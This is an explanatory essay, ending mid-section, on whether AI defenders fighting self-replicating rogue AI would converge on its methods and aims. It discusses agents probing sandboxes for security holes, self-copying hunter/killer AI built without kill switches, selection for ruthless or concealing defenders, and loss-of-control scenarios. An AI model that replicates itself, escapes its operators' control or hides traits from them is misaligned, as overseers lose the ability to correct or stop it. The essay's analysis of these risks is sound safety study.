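# Can AI Defenders Beat Rogue AI Without Becoming Like It?

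## What would it mean for AI defenders to imitate rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their control. An AI defender is an AI system that people use, under human authority, to detect, block or remove rogue AI. Security companies already sell early versions, and some researchers think stronger ones may one day have to hunt rogue systems across the internet. The worry is that in a long contest, a defender might adopt more and more of its opponent's methods until it shared the disregard for human limits that made the opponent dangerous. Others think the defender wouldn't need to do this because it would have a structural advantage, meaning an edge that comes from its side's position (resources, legal powers, allies, control of infrastructure) rather than from greater intelligence.

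A system can be rogue in this sense without having an agenda of its own. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. One agent in Sabin's account was assigned to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, and when it met obstacles it probed for security holes as another way in. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, cites skeptics who dislike the word "rogue" here because the agents were pursuing goals that humans had set. One of them, the computer scientist Vishal Misra, blamed lax security in the sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test agents. The skeptics have a point about goals, but the agent searching for divorce records still meets the definition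 in a small way, because nobody asked it to probe for security holes.

Planners worry about a much larger problem, loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The test incidents of 2026 fall well short of that. Still, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents taking over the internet could be only six to twelve months away, as Ortutay reports.

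### A rogue agent and its hunter

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a cloud account and the job of keeping a web service running. The agent copies itself onto a server it rents with the company's money, then onto others it breaks into with stolen passwords. The company notices and closes the account, but the copies elsewhere keep running and copying themselves. A government agency then assigns an AI defender to hunt them down.

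*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a self-replicating agent as one that puts a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the application code, and the software environment that runs them. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights first or depend on a service that the developer can cut off.

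Parts of the example already exist in laboratories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two similar test scenarios. In one, agents balance the workload of a running AI service, and the test is whether they replicate themselves in the process. In the other, agents face the threat of termination by an automated process that periodically scales down deployed services to reclaim resources. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and distinguishes a worm that humans launch on purpose from an agent that replicates on its own initiative, as in the running example. Laboratories have not produced the later stage that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which a self-sustaining population outlives its original task and no party can enforce shutdown everywhere.

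No AI defender has yet fought a long contest with a population of rogue AIs, so claims about how one would go rest on analogy, models and short experiments. Governments' nearest substitute for a real contest is rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organization RAND, in which a simulated US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

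### Four levels of imitation

An AI defender could imitate a rogue AI by using the same tools, matching its speed and autonomy, copying and modifying itself, or adopting the rogue AI's aims. These differ greatly, but people who say that defenders "must fight fire with fire" rarely say which they mean.

Defenders commonly use the same tools as attackers. The rogue copies get in through leaked passwords and exposed API keys (codes that let one program use another), so the defender scans for the same leaks and has the owners replace the keys first. The agents in Sabin's account relied on techniques of this kind. Jack Cable of the security firm Corridor, who helped to investigate them, called their hacks "quite rudimentary", and the usual remedies, patching known flaws and limiting access, still made many of the attacks harder. A defender can do all this even if a human must approve every action.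 Much of the work against such attackers does not require hunting them, because the copies cannot get in through a hole that the server's owner has closed.

Requiring human approval can make a defender too slow. Suppose a defender finds a copy of a rogue AI on a hospital's server at three in the morning. Its rules require approval from a duty officer before it disconnects the machine, the officer takes forty minutes, and by then the copy has spread to six other machines. That delay is part of the effectiveness a defender gives up by obeying laws, limiting damage and waiting for human approval. The agency could drop the approval step entirely, or drop it only for one reversible action, disconnecting a machine, where the owner has agreed beforehand. Gruetzemacher's proposed circuit breakers take a similar approach. They are automatic shutoffs, modelled on trading halts in stock markets, that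 act faster than any official and don't copy themselves. If the mechanism itself fails, the default is disconnection.

Gruetzemacher recommends breakers mainly for accidents, though. Against an adversary that adapts, the same framework calls for deliberate steps, each authorized at a higher level than the last, because a false alarm that shuts down a power grid could itself be a catastrophe. So even a planner who takes rogue AI very seriously does not want every defensive response to happen at machine speed.

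Now suppose the rogue AI's remaining copies are on machines whose owners do not respond. The defender could break in, install a copy of itself and fight there. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, sketches two tools that would do roughly this. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, modifying themselves to keep pace with it. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer would ideally build a kill switch into the vermin but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover and use it. This is troubling because, at this level of imitation, fighting the rogue AI gives defenders a reason to leave out a means of human control.

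Self-modification makes this worse. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that the agent in its experiments changed its own code several times after failing to break in or replicate. The researchers had confined the agent to virtual machines, and they concluded that containment must be enforced from a layer the agent cannot reach. In a laboratory, that layer is the host computer running the virtual machines. When a defender copies itself onto a stranger's server, its operators don't own any such layer.

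A defender could adopt its opponent's aims without changing dramatically. It would only have to be indifferent to harm, meaning that its objective gives harm no weight. If the agency scores its defender by the number of copies it removes and subtracts nothing for damage, wiping the hospital's server counts as a success. A defender could also start acquiring servers to keep itself running, which would be closer to the rogue agent's actual aim.

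The amount of harm a defense causes is a poor test of whether it imitates a rogue AI's aims. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response, governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. That could hurt far more people than a careless defender would, but it wouldn't imitate a rogue AI's aims, because people would have weighed the harm and authorized the response.

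A defender can therefore stop at any of these levels, and it need not reach them in order. For example, a slow defender that waits for every approval could still have a badly written objective. The last two levels cause the most concern because mistakes there are harder to correct. An agency can withdraw a tool or restore an approval step, but once a defender copies and rewrites itself, the agency may not know how many copies exist or whether they still run the code it tested. A defender that has abandoned its operators' aims and escaped their control is another rogue AI. The fear is that a long contest could lead to convergence, in which opponents grow alike because each adopts what works for the other, perhaps without anyone choosing that outcome.

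### What counts as winning

Elimination means that no copy of the rogue AI remains anywhere. Containment is a weaker standard, met if the rogue AI stays too small or too short-lived to do catastrophic harm, even if some of it survives. Survival of human control also depends on the defender, because people must still be able to decide what happens, including whether to switch the defender off.

A defender can contain a rogue AI and still be far from eliminating it. Suppose 10,000 rogue copies are running and the defender finds and shuts down 3,000 of them in a day. Its removal rate, the share of running copies it finds and shuts down in a given time, is 30 percent a day. If the other 7,000 make fewer than 3,000 new copies that day, the population shrinks, and if this continues, the defender has contained the AI. But the removal rate covers only running copies, so dormant ones may survive.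 Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When reports suggest that authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the system.

Gruetzemacher treats containment as a first step, in which "survival in a contained state is permissible". Neutralization has to follow, because lifting the measures while the threat persists would bring back the original danger, and Gruetzemacher thinks societies are unlikely to accept keeping them in place indefinitely. This is a fair warning about emergency shutdowns of networks and power. It applies less to containment by patching, monitoring and steady removal, which organizations already keep up year after year against ordinary malware.

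How much the defender needs to imitate rogue AI seems to depend on what counts as winning. Elimination favors a defender that copies itself, because it has to follow the last rogue copies wherever they hide. Vermeer proposes the hunter/killer AI specifically for eradication, and Gruetzemacher also sees that as its main role, since it could not quickly cut a rogue AI off from computing and power. Containment might need only shared tools, some automatic action and cooperation from cloud companies. If winning means keeping humans in control, a defender that adopts the rogue AI's aims has lost, however many copies it has deleted, and one that copies itself risks defeat.

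### Police or mirror image

Using AI to defend against AI is now a mainstream proposal. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The future is AI vs. AI*, reported in September that industry executives and researchers see more AI as the surest solution to the emerging security crisis. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for cybersecurity. The chip company Nvidia announced an open-source platform, involving more than 100 other companies, for monitoring and potentially quarantining AI agents. One argument for these efforts is that hackers and rogue agents, including the OpenAI agents that breached the AI platform Hugging Face, move too fast for a purely human response. Another is that people cannot list in advance every route a capable system might find around a rule. The products automate threat detection, patching and red teaming, which means attacking one's own systems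 to find the weak points. The industry has therefore embraced shared tools and much of the speed of machines, but nothing in Bomey and Sabin's account involves a defender that spreads itself across other people's machines. They add that humans will still have to set the priorities and goals.

Optimists expect more numerous and better-resourced good AI to police bad AI. In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described this as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. LeCun argues that many groups will build AI, some will succeed in making it controllable, and people can use those systems against any that go rogue. He added that bad people are "not going to have superior technology to the good people". This view assumes gradual progress, with time to correct guardrails that turn out wrong. Brown University (2026)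 quoted LeCun in April 2026 as still expecting human-level AI to take more than five years. If it comes sooner, developers will have had fewer chances to make those corrections. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) makes a related case to US policymakers, but treats human misuse as the main threat. It calls for defensive AI "that can fight back".

On the pessimistic view, a defender bound by rules either loses or has its rules removed. Approvals and limits on damage slow the defender or reduce its reach, and the rogue AI has no such constraints. If the two are otherwise evenly matched, a small handicap could decide the contest, so operators under pressure would remove the rules one at a time, each removal looking reasonable at the time. Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI capable enough for the job may be impossible to keep under human control. Gruetzemacher goes further and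 expects that it will likely have to be "as unconstrained as the rogue AI". These are judgments about tools that nobody has built, and both authors call them speculative or hypothetical. The two judgments are also not independent, since Gruetzemacher takes the idea from Vermeer and peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

LeCun and Vermeer disagree less than the slogans suggest. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread very quickly and describes progress and countermeasure as "a cat and mouse game", but does not predict that the police will be far cleverer than the rogue AI. That is not far from rough parity, where the best rogue systems are about as capable, system for system, as the best defenders. The police would then have to win by numbers and position. Vermeer, though doubtful, names such an advantage. A rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on machines it had broken into, while a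 hunter/killer AI could have whole data centers, which might make up for its constraints. How much this would help depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. The remaining disagreement is over whether the defender's structural advantage outweighs the disadvantage of its restraint.

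## Why would equally capable opponents push defenders to copy them?

The pessimists' case is clearest when the two sides are about equally capable, ignoring structural advantages. Operators then have the most to gain from removing a rule, because a far more capable defender could win while keeping its rules, and a far less capable one would probably lose even without them.

The argument then needs three more things to be true. The rogue AI must have a method that works, such as moving to a new machine within minutes of finding a password. A rule must keep the defender from responding in kind, and the defender must lose contests because of it, as when the duty officer's forty-minute delay let the copy on the hospital's server reach six more machines. Finally, someone must react to those losses by loosening the defender's rules or replacing it with a less restrained defender. That levels the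 contest until the rogue AI finds another method that the rules forbid. Over many rounds, the two sides would converge.

Any of these steps can fail. For example, a rogue AI steals passwords because it has no other way into a server, but a defender that can ask the server's owner for access gains little by stealing them.

### Copying on purpose and selection without a decision

Defenders might come to resemble rogue AI because an operator studies the opponent and copies it. The same thing might happen through selection, if operators run many defenders, expand whichever do best, and after a while are left with ones that resemble the opponent, even though nobody meant to copy it.

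The difference matters because someone who copies on purpose knows roughly what they are copying and can refuse the rest. An agency that stops requiring the duty officer's approval has made a decision that people can argue about and reverse. Selection, however, spreads whatever improves results, including traits nobody has examined. If one vendor's defender scores well partly because it ignores damage to the machines it cleans, an agency that looks only at the scores will buy more of it.

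The best-known argument that competition makes rivals alike comes from international relations. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each must keep up with what works for the others or suffer. One of his examples was the Prussian general staff, a system of military planning that the other major continental powers imitated after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The operators of an AI defender would be in a similar position if nobody else could rescue them from a rogue AI.

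Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that states do not always copy the leading powers promptly or uniformly. A vulnerable state has a reason to copy a stronger one, but it may instead look for an innovation that counters the stronger state's methods. For instance, a country that faces a large tank force can build its own tanks or buy cheap missiles that destroy tanks. Waltz also acknowledged that states rarely die, so those that fail to copy often survive.

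States can copy a rival's methods without adopting its aims. French officers who adopted Prussian methods of planning still wanted to defeat Germany. Waltz's argument therefore gives defenders a reason to copy their opponents' tools and perhaps their autonomy, but it offers little reason to expect that defenders will also adopt their opponents' aims. Whether they do depends more on selection.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

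Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries may shape future AI more than its designers' intentions do. The argument rests on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

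None of these conditions requires genes, or even reproduction. Retention occurs if engineers build a new agent from an old one, or if one agent imitates another. Hendrycks gives the example of Google's Chrome, which spread so well that Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same underlying technology. With AI the process could be very fast, because a generation might last minutes.

Hendrycks then argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones. For example, an agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may seldom break the law, but it has every option available to an agent under the rule "never break the law", and some more. It will therefore do better whenever an undetected crime would help. Hendrycks also concludes that the most successful agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread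 at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

Hendrycks writes about AI in general, but AI defenders seem to meet the same conditions. Vendors sell different defenders, each version builds on the last, and customers buy more of whatever works. A defender could become more ruthless this way even if no engineer intended it.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that such an extreme conclusion needed a formal model rather than a string of verbal arguments. He wanted any model to include two things. The first is that people will, at least for a while, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people do not look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for serving the interests of whoever hired it, and can stop investing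 in AIs that stop doing the work.

A toy model shows how much depends on Cowen's first point. Suppose the agency runs 100 defenders, ten of which have loose rules about damage. Every month it expands or shrinks each kind in proportion to its score, keeping the total at 100. A strict defender removes 50 rogue copies a month and a loose one removes 60. If R(0) is the starting ratio of loose to strict defenders, here 10/90, the ratio after n months is

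R(n) = R(0) × (loose score / strict score)ⁿ

The ratio of loose defenders to other defenders grows by a factor of 1.2 each month, and loose defenders become the majority in the thirteenth month. A smaller advantage would have the same effect more slowly, so breaking the rules doesn't have to help very often for loose defenders to become the majority.

If the agency takes 15 points a month off a loose defender's score for the damage it does, the loose defenders score 45 against 50 and their share shrinks. But if the agency notices only half the damage, the loose defenders score 52.5 and become the majority in a little under four years. The numbers are invented, and no real agency would be so mechanical. Still, the model suggests that Cowen and Hendrycks could both be right, depending on whether the people who choose the defenders detect enough of the harm and penalize it enough.

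### Breeding defenders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich also object to Hendrycks's inference. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek, obedient breeds. In their view, the result depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. They consider AI systems domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

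Competition between the breeders need not change this. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where flying has become much safer despite hard competition between airlines, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring about AI defenders. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs for aggression, and that a military could select AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". A defender selected only for how many copies it removes would be rather like a fighting dog. The comparison with airlines is also weaker here, because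 passengers can avoid a dangerous airline, but a hospital may have had no say in choosing the careless defender that wipes its server.

An AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to do this must already be somewhat selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it would not help an agency that already had such a defender, because the agency's scoring would miss the hidden harm.

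Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, many generations of selection could produce systems that strive for dominance and resist shutdown. A self-sustaining rogue population would already be under this selection, and a defender that spread across strangers' servers to hunt it would come under the same selection.

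Copying alone would not be enough, because selection can't act on identical copies. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution for this reason. But a defender that also rewrote itself would produce variation, and the versions that lasted longest would tend to be those that were hardest to shut down, for their own operators as well as for the enemy. This seems the most plausible route from imitating a rogue AI's methods to imitating its aims. It might not be the usual one, since Boudry and Friederich expect a very capable AI to plan its own changes instead of leaving them to blind selection. In that case, what the defender became would depend on its original aims.

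### An experiment with warring programs

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this kind of selection in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Because the memory does not separate code from data, warriors can overwrite one another. Some scatter lethal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some scan for enemies before striking.

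Each run started with one human-written warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote and repeatedly altered programs to find one that could beat it. In the full version of the method, each later round's warrior had to do well against the original and the winners of all earlier rounds. A warrior scored more the longer it survived and the fewer rivals survived alongside it. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

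As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved each warrior against a single fixed opponent, using 294 human-written opponents in all. Together, these warriors beat or tied 96.3 percent of the opponents, but they were specialists, and the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent. Evolving warriors against a growing series of opponents made them more general. Across 96 independent runs, each from a different starting warrior, new champions beat or tied a larger average share of 317 human-written test opponents as the rounds progressed.

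The runs also became more alike in behavior, although they had no contact with each other. Kumar and colleagues recorded each champion's scores against all the test opponents and found that these profiles varied less across runs in later rounds. The programs' source code remained about as varied as before when compared using a model that turns text into lists of numbers. The convergence in behavior was weak and did not appear in every run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

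This is some evidence that a shared problem can make competitors alike without any copying. "Behavior" here means results against the same opponents, though, so two warriors can behave alike while using different tactics. When each round's warrior faced only the previous champion, the results also contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using the full history of opponents cut the number of cycles by 77 percent. A defender that adapts only to its latest attacker might fall into similar cycles.

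The warriors that did best on average launched many threads, or parallel lines of execution, and an enemy has to stop every one. A thread is not a full copy of a program, but running many threads gives similar protection, which fits the worry about self-copying.

The experiment cannot show whether competition changes values, because the researchers gave every warrior the same goal and kept it fixed. Core War also has no laws, no bystanders and no operator who might want to switch a warrior off, so no warrior had to give up effectiveness to obey a rule. A closer test would add memory belonging to a third party and penalize certain warriors for damaging it. Researchers could then see whether the penalized warriors disappear, and whether anything they do makes up for the handicap.

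### Would good AI lose?

Convergence also depends on defenders losing often enough for someone to change them. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities, would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack resources. Stopping bad AGIs might also require preventing them from existing, which is harder than fighting them one at a time. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

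Only some of these reasons push a defender to imitate its opponent. If people's distrust holds the defender back, giving it more freedom may help, and that does make it more like a rogue AI. An advantage for attackers doesn't create the same pressure. If a rogue AI releases a dangerous virus, for example, the defender needs vaccines and clean air, because releasing another virus wouldn't stop the first. The defender may lose if it lacks them, but it still has no reason to copy the rogue AI.

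Byrnes considers three extreme measures that might still work, though none looks likely to be both available and safe. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build an enormous defense system after an AGI-related catastrophe. The third is to build a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, which means it would not let people correct it or switch it off. It might keep good aims permanently, but people would give up control of it as soon as they turned it on.

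Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), reaches conclusions similar to Byrnes's by a somewhat different route. Herd hopes that a government with AGI would declare a global moratorium on further AGI development and use its own AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible. This would stop rivals before they reached rough parity.

The Effective Altruism Forum analysis *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the law also handicaps defenders. If a defensive AI does what its operators intend, those people or companies are liable for what it does. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can break into and hire people with stolen money. LeCun's good AI might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad AI. A security company has few legal options outside its clients' servers, and even defenders backed by the state have limited powers. Police can act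 only after someone breaks a law, and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but its target may treat this as an act of war.

Legislators could give defenders wider powers, but according to the analysis, permissive rules might themselves threaten citizens or make their lives worse. The analysis also lists advantages that a lawful defender may have, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities, and describes the overall balance as uncertain. The law does put defenders at a disadvantage, but this pushes them to copy their opponents only if their other advantages don't make up for it.

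The most pessimistic part of the analysis is the "single domain theorem." If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defense fails, however strong it is elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, so the open question is whether such a domain exists. If it does, operators would have a strong reason to loosen the rules there, but no reason to loosen them everywhere else. In biology, which the analysis rates as strongly favoring attackers, looser rules for a software defender might not help much.

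### Armor instead of a hunt

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a reason to think rough parity might help defenders. He was replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worst branch, the leading AI releases quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

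Buterin estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. If the effects multiply, that is an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. In cybersecurity, a superintelligent bug finder would be a serious danger if only attackers had it, but developers who also have it can find flaws before they release their software. Buterin therefore expects mature cybersecurity to favor defense strongly, though he admits he is more optimistic about this than many experts in the field.

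None of these measures requires a defender to behave like a rogue AI. Buterin wants more defenses that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack. A hunter/killer AI would carry the same risk, because a rogue AI that captured it could enter and disable machines everywhere.

Defensive measures have limits. Buterin assumes that the leading AI has not taken control of every local police and security force, cannot hack all the defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that they don't need defenses. A country whose power grid resists hacking could still lose a war to a much larger army of robots. Buterin accepts that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, and he calls his whole argument speculative. Many of the measures would also take years to install. If an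 agency faces a rogue AI before then, hunting it may be the only quick response available.

### When the argument goes through

The more closely defenders imitate rogue AI, the stronger the conditions needed to push them to do it. Using the same tools requires no special circumstances. Operators would have reason to give up human approval only if waiting for it caused defeats that a narrower permission, such as letting a defender disconnect a hospital's server, could not prevent. Defenders would have reason to copy themselves only if rogue copies were on machines that no cooperative owner, cloud company or police force could reach, and leaving them there was intolerable. If containment is enough, a defender can often protect the surrounding machines instead.

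A defender could move toward its opponent's aims if the people who select it reward removals and overlook most of the harm, or if it copies and rewrites itself where nobody can select it. Both processes take time. In the toy model, a 20 percent advantage took more than a year of monthly rounds to produce a majority of loose defenders, so selection would have little effect in a contest that ended in a week. Deliberate changes can be much faster. For example, a frightened agency could remove every approval rule in one night.

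The pressure to copy also depends on rough parity lasting, because a rogue AI that pulls far ahead will beat restrained and unrestrained defenders alike. It also depends on operators being unable to agree on limits. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. Such an agreement could stop vendors from undercutting one another's rules, but it would not bind the rogue AI, so defenders would still need some other advantage to offset the disadvantage of following the rules.

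## How large an advantage would pay for restraint?

The advantage defenders need to make up for following their rules depends on how the contest works. If restraint halves the effectiveness of each copy of a defender, the defenders might need only 40 percent more copies in one kind of contest and twice as many in another. In some contests, no number of extra copies would help. A few simple models show why, but all their numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the inputs for a long contest with rogue AI.

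### Copying everything except the aims

Suppose unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with people's, controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people control the other 99 percent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asks whether people could then expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. He credits Jessica Taylor with a symmetry argument that they could. If people were divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gained influence as effectively as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and together they would keep 99 percent.

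The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a rogue AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one and gain about as much. If the rogue AI gets rich by running a company, an aligned AI, which does what its operators want, can run a similar company and pay them the profits. They can decide later what to do with the money. If the assumption is true, defenders could copy a rogue AI's methods without adopting its aims, and those aims give it no advantage.

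If this assumption were exactly true, a defender willing to copy everything would need no extra resources. A restrained defender refuses to copy some things, so it needs enough extra resources to make up for them. Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He also points out that a large majority can instead stop the minority without copying it. A cloud company does this when it closes a rogue AI's account.

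In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, so an AI that defers to their judgment will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replies that people don't need to choose each step. They could tell the AI to gather resources and keep those resources under human control. This would reduce the disadvantage of deferring, but people would then depend on the AI's judgment about what keeps them in control. An agency would face the same tradeoff if, instead of approving every disconnection, it gave its AI a general instruction to protect the network.

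### Threats, scruples and waste

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't give it the aims they want, they can't turn their larger resources into defenders they can use.

Other failures would remain even if people solved that problem. Suppose 99 percent of agents want one kind of future and 1 percent want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it would lose what it is trying to protect. An AI that doesn't need food or clean air could similarly threaten to release an engineered plague, although Christiano notes that the AI might depend on fragile infrastructure.

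A bigger lead helps against such a threat only if it makes the threat fail. Otherwise, a majority of 99.99 percent can lose the world as easily as one of 99 percent. Removing a defender's rules wouldn't help either, since the defender would be just as exposed as long as it cared about people. The useful response is to spend resources on making people harder to kill.

The effect of ordinary scruples is easier to estimate. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and people have 99. The AI spends everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth and live on the rest. People then put in 9.9 units against the AI's 1, and the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. That is a serious loss, but people still have most of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI, which the majority might partly reverse, for example through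 taxes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more about aims that give a lasting advantage. His July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* describes "locust-like" values, which favor growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. The unaligned AI in a standard example wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It has a reason to avoid waste, since it needs resources for this, and people could make a deal with it that saves resources for both sides. An agent with locust-like values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and people couldn't bargain with it over the waste because it likes the waste.

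A rogue AI that valued only its number of copies would crash a hospital's server if that let it spread slightly faster. A defender that cares about the hospital can't do the same without giving up its aims. In the talk, Carlsmith proposes preventing such systems from arising or growing too strong, but also warns that the control this requires could become oppressive or stop societies from learning. One commenter thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space, in which case such systems couldn't easily take what others already hold. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about this.

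Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single quantity, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. The models that follow still use a single quantity, so each describes only one kind of contest.

### How long a lead lasts

Let A be the defenders' resources divided by the rogue AI's. Let d be the rogue side's extra growth rate, meaning its monthly growth rate minus the defenders'. If d stays the same, the rogue AI catches up after T months, where

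T = ln(A) / d

and ln is the natural logarithm. With d = 0.1, the rogue AI gains about 10 percent on the defenders each month, and a 1,000-fold lead lasts about 69 months. With d = 0.5, it gains about 65 percent each month, and the same lead lasts 14 months.

Because the time defenders can stay ahead grows with the logarithm of their lead, a much bigger lead adds little time. Doubling the lead from 1,000-fold to 2,000-fold adds seven months at the slower rate and about six weeks at the faster one. To stay ahead for two years, the defenders would need an 11-fold lead at the slower rate and more than a 160,000-fold lead at the faster one.

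This also means that giving up a fixed share of its resources shortens a defender's lead much less than growing more slowly does, if the lead is large. Suppose an agency spends half its computing power on testing its defenders and checking their work. That halves its lead once, so in the slow case the lead lasts 62 months instead of 69. Now suppose its rules slow its growth instead, perhaps because a committee must approve every new server, and d rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The lead then lasts only 35 months.

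In practice, neither side would grow at a constant rate. A rogue AI would probably slow down once it had taken the easiest machines, and defenders could slow it further by patching software and cutting off stolen accounts. A lead gives them time to do this. If they bring d down to zero, the lead stops shrinking, and they can keep their rules indefinitely.

### How quickly defenders must remove copies

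Containment depends on how long each rogue copy survives. Let W be the time the rogue population would take to double if nobody removed any copies, and let L be the average time a copy runs before a defender shuts it down. Each copy produces new ones at a rate of ln(2)/W, and defenders remove copies at a rate of 1/L. The population shrinks if removal is faster, which means that

L < W / ln(2), or about 1.44 × W

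If the copies would double every week if none were lost, their number falls only when their average lifetime is under about ten days. With an average lifetime of five days, the population halves about every week, and 10,000 copies would fall to one in about three months. With an average lifetime of 20 days, the population doubles about every two weeks.

A forty-minute wait for a duty officer to approve a disconnection makes almost no difference to a ten-day limit. But in the earlier example, the copy on the hospital's server reached six more machines in those forty minutes. If every copy spread that fast, the population would double about every 14 minutes, and defenders would have to remove each copy within about 21 minutes on average. The wait for approval would make containment impossible, however many defenders the agency had. The population would soon run out of vulnerable machines, but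 it could do a lot of damage first. The agency would have to authorize disconnections in advance or make the machines harder to enter.

The number of copies matters more when there are too many for the defenders to handle. If the agency can remove at most 3,000 copies a day, it can hold back a population of about 30,000 that would otherwise double weekly. A larger population will grow even if the agency removes 3,000 copies every day. An agency that acts early can therefore manage with a much smaller force.

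An average lifetime can also hide the copies that matter most. Suppose 100 of 10,000 copies are on machines that no defender can reach, and they keep doubling weekly on other such machines. In less than seven weeks there are 10,000 of them, even if the defenders have removed all the others. These copies could tempt an agency to let its defender copy itself too.

### What ten times the numbers is worth

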